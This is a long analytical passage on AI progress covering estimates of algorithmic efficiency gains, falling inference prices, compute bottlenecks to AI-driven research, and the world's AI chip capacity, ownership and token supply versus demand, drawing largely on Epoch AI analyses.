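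Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues found no saving even half that large in their data. They also assumed that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho describes this objection in a later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and concedes that it may be devastating.

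*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures ability more broadly. It combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and relates the score to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and a new group of colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

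e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate of improvement. Ho and his colleagues estimated k from only twelve models. The value from Llama 2 alone, 0.20, gives a fourfold improvement a year, while the 0.12 from Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. They doubted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

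*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The post draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute for their level of ability, and estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

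| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction of text | 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score, most capable models | To 2025 | 6× (1–50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score, best algorithms | To 2025 | 9× (3–40×) |
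| MIRI | Combined score, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference arises because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. A developer who wants to match last year's best model knows that it can be done, often has a good idea how, and can train a new model on the old one's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for predicting how soon smaller companies will be able to copy an ability, but it probably overstates how fast the compute requirement is falling for something nobody has done yet.

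Distillation, or training one model with another as its teacher, can appear to save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That thirtyfold saving disappears if you count the teacher's training. The same problem arises when a large model generates synthetic training data for a small one, because the usual estimates count only the small model's training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled, but developers don't always reveal how they trained a model.

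Better data may account for much of the progress even without a teacher. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests that data explains a large share of the improvement. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often synthetic text that targets the skills they want, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data. None of the estimates separates the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Data that targets a skill reduces the compute needed for that skill, but there is less reason to expect it to help with abilities that nobody has made data for.

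Some of the measured gains may not be real. Later models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, or on the test questions themselves. Many of them also reason at length before answering, so they save training compute partly by using more inference compute. People raised both objections to the 60-fold figure. One reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites three levels of ability at which the compute needed fell between 16- and 26-fold a year. A commenter thought even that range was probably too high, though reasonable for benchmark scores.

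Comparing individual models released close together can give badly wrong estimates of algorithmic progress. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart and differed fivefold in training compute, which extrapolates to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Two laboratories with different methods can produce such a difference without any new discovery in that month. Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests progress of two- to fivefold a year.

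Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year once training after the main run is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. He adds that the guess might change from day to day. Over five years, the low end of that range compounds to a factor of 32 and the high end to about 300 million, so a forecast that uses only one rate deserves little weight.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

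All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. They trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, with various amounts of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

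So a thirtyfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled the transformer's advantage. If this pattern continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. By the same pattern, that growth alone would roughly double the transformer's advantage each year. A researcher comparing new models with old ones would record this as algorithmic progress, although developers were only using an invention from 2017 at a larger scale.

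Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues don't attribute to the transformer comes from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, which also helps more at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law over a decade.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, about sevenfold. The estimates differ largely because that study's formula assumes that switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Under that assumption the transformer's advantage can barely grow, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues found a 352-fold gain at about 10²² FLOP by letting the scaling slopes differ between architectures.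 Ho and his colleagues had also tried formulas in which the slopes changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so their data could not rule out gains that grow with scale.

But the experiments are also too small to settle the matter. Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing above 10¹⁸ FLOP, and no LSTM above 10¹⁷, so the claim about 10²³ extends the pattern by at least five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't explain everything, since models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely reason for that improvement. I think it is well supported that some important gains depend on scale, but how large they become is an open question.

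This matters most to anyone with a small compute budget. If gains grow with scale as they did in these experiments, a run with a ten-thousandth of the compute gets about a fiftieth of the advantage. A method that cuts the compute needed for the largest training runs by a factor of 1,000 may therefore do little for someone trying to train a capable system on a few chips. It also matters to forecasters, because the scaling laws behind the requirements for transformative AI already describe transformers and so include the benefit of replacing the LSTM. A forecaster who lowers such a requirement threefold a year is assuming that new inventions or better data will keep producing gains of that size.

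### The falling price of a given performance

The price of using AI, which is a different measure from the compute needed to train it, has fallen even faster than most estimates of that compute. In *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is about 13-fold a year, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

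They looked at five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, and at each date found the cheapest model that could reach a given score. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they counted the full cost of a task, including all the tokens a model uses, not just the price per token. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

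Several things besides algorithms lower this price. Chips improve, and Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the gain at about 49% a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove that gain leaves a factor of nearly nine. Profit margins also shrink as competitors catch up. On average across the benchmarks, the price falls by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model has just reached a new level, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest this is because the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra, though they didn't test this explanation.

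*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove these other causes. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes it as then keeping only open models, whose prices should contain little extra profit, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. This matches the threefold estimate for training, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures the price of running a model and the other the compute needed to train it. A developer can make a small model cheaper to run at a given performance by training it for longer, which lowers the price but raises the training compute.

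Meanwhile, the cost of reaching new levels of performance has risen. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's estimate that training a frontier language model has become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020. A 13-fold yearly fall in price is therefore good evidence of how cheaply people can use an existing ability, but weak evidence of how much compute the first transformative system will need.

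### Does finding better algorithms take compute?

Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. One comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic advances would never have happened if compute had not become cheaper. It says that researchers credit insight afterwards but made the advances by trial and error, and might not have run the experiments at twice the price. This is plausible but hard to check, because compute became cheaper over the same period as the new ideas appeared. Running modern programs on old machines, or holding contests to train the best model on a fixed budget, shows what known methods can do with little compute, but not whether anyone could have discovered those methods with so little.

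Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research output R depends equally on researchers, L, and experiment compute, K:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Starting from one unit each of researchers and compute, a thousandfold increase in researchers alone, perhaps by having AI do the research, raises output about 270-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles. If σ is close to zero, output barely rises, because each project needs a fixed amount of compute.

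Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In their baseline model, compute and researchers were strong substitutes, so the process could run without more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, σ was about zero.

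The alternative model measures research compute by how many frontier-scale experiments it allows. A company with 10²⁷ FLOP for research can run a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, but only ten of 10²⁶. If useful experiments must be the larger size, and that size grows tenfold along with the research budget, the company can still run only ten. The right value of σ therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough to replace frontier-scale ones.

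Some evidence suggests that small experiments often don't predict results at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. And if the most valuable algorithms are those whose advantage grows with scale, researchers are least likely to notice them in small experiments. But a better researcher might learn to predict large-scale results from small runs. Whitfill and Wu had little data, especially on research compute and wages, and they plan randomized experiments to measure σ more directly. For now, their two models support opposite conclusions, and the case for the alternative seems somewhat stronger.

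Even unlimited compute might not let a million AI researchers work a million times as fast as one. Models of research usually allow for this with a parameter λ, where multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. With a constant λ, more researchers always help. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that there may be a firmer limit, because progress may be capped by how well someone can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Such a cap would reduce the value of running many AI researchers on existing hardware.

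*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes λ and distinguishes two kinds of software progress, efficiency and capability. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology yields η% more AI research from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. Because the tasks complement one another, a few that AI can't do may hold up the rest, and greater efficiency alone doesn't let AI do them. The model keeps the stock of chips fixed but explicitly leaves aside the possibility that training or experiment compute holds progress back, so its results can't show that existing chips are enough for an intelligence explosion.

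Cunningham and colleagues connect the compute needed for discovery with gains that depend on scale in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement in capability the growth of training compute doesn't explain. The standard model is

C = A × T,

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, capability doubles, however little compute there is. Cunningham and colleagues consider this model wrong, because past progress has favored large scales. They contrast it with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as T is greater than A. Beyond that point, AI researchers could make a great leap in algorithms and see no benefit until somebody built more data centers.

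The extreme alternative is only an illustration, and the evidence for gains that depend on scale comes from small experiments. But a milder version would still change forecasts considerably. Forecasters often use past growth in A to estimate the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when the total research effort so far doubles. If part of that growth came from larger training runs, their estimates are too high. Epoch AI notes that many of these forecasts also assume threefold progress a year, which may be too low. Assuming tenfold instead would roughly double the estimated return, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3. Weighing both errors, Ho thinks an intelligence explosion without more hardware is less likely than he used to believe, though he doesn't rule it out. Better data could get around the limit if AI researchers can produce it without larger training runs, but nobody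 has measured how much that would help.

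## How much AI computing capacity does the world have?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. By the middle of 2026, the total was about 31 million. Both figures are based on estimates by Epoch AI, which infers sales from financial reports, prices and scattered company statements because most companies that design AI chips don't reveal how many they sell.

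### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers the specialised AI chips that the largest designers have delivered since 2022. Epoch measures their capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

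Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI divides this revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly by following what its executives tell investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. The H20, a much slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, makes a simple example. It brought in $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, at about $11,400 a chip, and each one counts as 0.15 H100e:

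$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 400,000 chips, and 400,000 × 0.15 ≈ 60,000 H100e.

If Nvidia had earned the same revenue from ordinary H100s, at about $25,600 each, it would have sold 180,000 H100e. Mistakes in dividing up the revenue can therefore matter as much as mistakes about prices. Prices are also uncertain. Press reports put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and it is often unclear whether that includes part of the server's price.

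Google has its chips made through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing what Google pays Broadcom by the cost of making each chip plus Broadcom's profit on it. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least sure about Amazon, which has disclosed some sales of one type of chip but little else. Most of the 90% intervals for a particular chip and quarter extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

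### How well does the method match Nvidia's own figures?

In a rare disclosure in late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

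The Hopper figures agree well, partly because Epoch AI had adjusted its price estimates in light of Huang's statement. The Blackwell figures are a better test, and the model's estimate for them is about 15% too low. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the missing 460,000 chips would add a little over a million H100e, or about 7% of everything sold by then. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs.

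### The total and its growth

The first three figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The fourth is the first multiplied by 2.6, Epoch AI's later estimate of how much the total grew in the following year. The last is an extrapolation.

| End of | Sold since 2022, in H100e |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 12 million |
| September 2025 | 16 million |
| December 2025 | 20 million |
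| June 2026 | 31 million |
| December 2026 | About 50 million, if sales keep to their trend |

Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI earlier reported that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this average includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge in orders. According to Epoch AI's analysis of October 2026, the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

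SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 20 million H100e have a peak speed of 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. If 16 million H100e all worked on one training run for a year at 40% utilization, the run would reach about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This equals the lowest of the requirements compared earlier, Davidson's threshold for automating a fifth of cognitive tasks, restated for 2025 algorithms, and is a tenth of the next lowest. No developer could assemble such a run, because the chips belong to many companies, are in data centers all over the world and are busy with other work.

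### What the count leaves out

Chips start running some time after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The whole delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale while the chip is still on its way to a server manufacturer. If the whole delay is three months, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it is six months, 12 million were. The difference is large because the total is growing quickly.

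Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. This matters much less, again because growth has been so fast. Its published figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped every chip from those years, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%. Early failures among newer chips could matter more.

The count also excludes gaming graphics cards, chips in cars, phones and ordinary computers. Older estimates of the world's computing capacity were meant to include nearly everything. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that all general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. AI Impacts put the world's capacity at the end of 2015 at between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The upper figure for 2015 equals the peak 8-bit speed of only 750,000 H100s, though the comparison is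 crude because an 8-bit operation is much less work than the operations in those counts. Ordinary computers could add something to the modern total, but most would be of little use for large models because they have too little fast memory and only slow connections to one another.

Finally, the count uses peak speed and ignores utilization, which varies with the work and is often lowest when a model is writing.

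### Memory and the Inference Performance Index

To generate one token, a chip has to read every active parameter of the model from memory. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second and perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 590 operations per byte read. But a parameter stored in one byte is used in only two operations per token. A chip serving a single user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory and runs at about a third of one percent of its peak speed.

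Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. With about 300 users, the arithmetic and the reading would take equally long. However, the chip must also read the intermediate results it has stored for each user's text, which users can't share and which grow with the length of the text. Models now often work as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the text for one task may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so memory remains the limit even with many users.

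Training and reading a prompt make better use of a chip's peak speed, because the computer processes many tokens together. Mint's *OpenAI's Jalapeño chip claims major AI speed boost*, an article about a chip that OpenAI designed for running models, says that reading the prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Bandwidth therefore seems a better measure than FLOP/s of the world's capacity to run models. Counting chips in H100e treats the H200 as equal to the H100, although SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H200 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory.

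The speed of a large model also depends on the connections between chips, because the model has to run on many chips that exchange data. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the cost and speed of generating tokens from four limits: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and the delay in sending a message. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a measure based on a similar approach, the Inference Performance Index. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

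By this measure, the capacity sold up to mid-2026 was 4.6 times that of a year earlier, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They make up half of the world's peak speed but 73% of its capacity for this kind of work. One GB300, the most powerful Blackwell version, can handle eight times as many requests as an H200. Much of that gain must come from larger memory, faster links between chips and arithmetic with even shorter numbers, because the closely related B200 has only 1.7 times the bandwidth of an H200.

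Using the index matters most when estimating how many copies of an agent the world could run. It is little help in estimating training capacity, and it would give different results for short conversations. The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 allows for uncertainty about which chips companies sold, but not about whether this workload is typical. When Epoch AI tested the index with Kimi K3, an open model, GB300 chips reached only about half the predicted output. The growth rate is still right if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it is too high if they come closer to their predicted output because programmers have had more time to tune software for them. Growth should also slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year before, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform to bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300.

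### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Google owned the most AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with about a quarter of the world's total, or 5 million H100e. Meta owned about 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Capacity is even more concentrated by location. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smugglers may have brought in around a third of China's share.

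Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading American laboratories use for research, training and serving customers combined. The last column of the table shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

| Laboratory | H100e in December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
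| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is well supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to H100e by estimating the mix of chips. For DeepMind and Meta, it has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips among different uses. Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Google and Meta also need many chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts,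 videos and advertisements people see.

Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running capacity. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that they probably used less than half. That is right if chips take three months to start working, but if they take six months, the share is 51%. The rest of the world's chips run recommender systems, open models, smaller developers' products, and models for images, biology or robotics.

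Whether anyone can train a transformative model depends more on how much computing capacity a single laboratory has than on the world total. If OpenAI had used all its chips for one 100-day training run at 40% utilization, the run would have used about 10²⁸ FLOP. In practice, OpenAI needed about half of its chips to serve customers and presumably used much of the other half for experiments.

The leading laboratories have been increasing their share of the world's computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and it has rented an entire data center from its competitor SpaceXAI. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's capacity, and quadruple theirs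 every year while the world's triples, have about 80% within five years. After that they can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

### What limits the supply?

An AI chip needs three scarce components: the silicon that does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the silicon and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced silicon production. TSMC could therefore make more silicon for AI by making less for phones and laptops. Packaging and memory had almost no spare capacity, so increasing their supply requires new production lines.

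Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* identifies memory as perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. A Micron executive said then that he hadn't seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. Prices of memory for phones, cars and game consoles also rose. The shortage makes it harder to build the chips that run agents best, because they need the most memory.

Electricity supply is slower to expand. The chips sold by early 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. A data center typically needs about twice as much power as the chips inside it, so the total would be comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips still grows by about 80% a year. Utilities and governments rarely build power plants that fast.

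Money may be the first limit on growth in computing capacity. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Chips have also delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year by one of Epoch AI's estimates and 49% by another, so 70% growth in spending buys 2.2 to 2.5 times as much capacity each year. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To keep up the pace, they would have to borrow more or earn much more from AI. Epoch AI thinks fourfold annual growth from such a base would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

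### Is the world on course for 100 million?

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. Estimated sales so far are consistent with that. If the capacity sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will reach about 120 million by then. A little under 100 million of that will be running if installation takes three months. If quarterly sales stop growing in late 2026, when the trend puts them at about 10 million H100e, the total sold will be about 90 million. The total would fall far short of the projection only if sales fell, for example because of a financial crash or a war over Taiwan.

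The projection was good, but its success is only weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. Chip production had followed a steady trend that could be extended, but there was no comparable trend for predicting how much AI research 100 million H100e would automate.

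## Is the demand for AI computation larger than the supply?

During 2026, AI companies limited how much customers could use their services, and the price of renting AI chips rose steeply. Whether there is a shortage of compute depends on that price. If an hour on a chip rents for $3, everyone who expects to gain more than $3 from it wants one, and there is a shortage if they want more hours than the owners offer. A high enough price would end the shortage without any new chips. The compute that transformative AI needs depends on algorithms rather than on price, so a shortage doesn't show that the world has too little compute for it.

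Almost any supply of computation looks short if customers pay nothing extra for using more of it, and for a long time most AI users paid little or nothing extra. BCG's *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets* describes how flat subscriptions hid the cost of each answer, so providers handled surges by slowing or limiting use instead of charging more.

### How many tokens could the newest chips produce?

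Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model and roughly level with GPT-5. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which together provided about 40% of the world's peak AI computing speed. Epoch AI assumes that all of these chips run in racks of 72.

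Epoch AI times reading a prompt and writing an answer separately, because reading takes mostly arithmetic and writing takes mostly memory bandwidth. Suppose one rack of GB200s serves B users at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

Reading 8,000 tokens for one user requires 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, for the parameters. This takes 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and relating the tokens to one another brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack must also fetch the parameters from memory. They fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so fetching them takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does this only once for all the users. With more than one or two users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

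To write text, the rack has to fetch the parameters again for every token. With many users, it needs nearly all trillion of them, because different tokens pass through different parts of the network. Fetching them a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the result. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for fetching the stored results of their own text, and at most 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

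Providers can overlap the phases by reading new prompts with the arithmetic units that writing leaves idle. The time for a batch of B users is then the larger of these two:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds;
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

They are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that point, more users don't increase the output, and the rack writes 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second. Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives slightly over 600,000. It also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. This can triple writing speed while memory is the limit, but it doesn't help with reading.

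Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of the nearly identical Kimi K2.5. The runs came from InferenceX, a collection of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This lowers the estimate of the rack's output to 400,000 tokens per second. That may still be too high, because the fastest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

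By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough chips for 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of the faster GB300s. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of their combined output, and the last column adds the input tokens they would process in the same time.

| Tokens per request, input and output | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
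| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest prompt to the longest, which is 16 times as long, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the length. The figure of 500 million is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the chips read all 128,000 tokens again for each 1,000 they write. An agent in the middle of a task can usually reuse stored results from its previous step. By the same formulas, output could then be several times higher and would be limited by memory.

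The estimate also depends on which model the chips run. Kimi's developer charges $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, while Kimi sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi token, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many. The estimate also assumes that the Blackwells do no training or research, but it leaves out the other 60% of the world's capacity.

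### How many tokens do people want?

Google publishes the most useful series of token counts. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 1.2 billion per second. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second.

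Google's figure very likely includes input, and the worldwide total probably does too. If so, the worldwide total should be compared with the last column of the table, and the Blackwells could have processed 13 to 36 times that amount with a model the size of Kimi. Epoch AI is more cautious and says there was enough capacity for short and medium prompts. It seems to have compared the 5 billion with output alone, which makes the capacity for long prompts look too small.

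Epoch AI also asks what would happen if programmers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of the developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which gives 14 million daily users. Two companies suggest how much each might want:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Fourteen million people would need roughly 200 million per second.
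- Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. At Kimi's prices this buys 25 million output tokens, and 14 million people would need 4 billion per second.

The upper figure is a spending limit, not measured use. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend about $1 trillion a year, as much as the world's annual capital spending on AI. Some employers may find $300 a day per engineer worthwhile, but most probably would not at present.

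Even a demand of 4 billion output tokens per second is less than the 6 billion that the Blackwells could generate with prompts of 25,000 tokens. It would exceed supply only if prompts were much longer, which would also change the demand estimates. At 128 input tokens per output token, for example, Meta's total amounts to only 180,000 output tokens per employee per day, and the lower estimate of demand falls to 30 million per second.

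### Does demand grow faster than supply?

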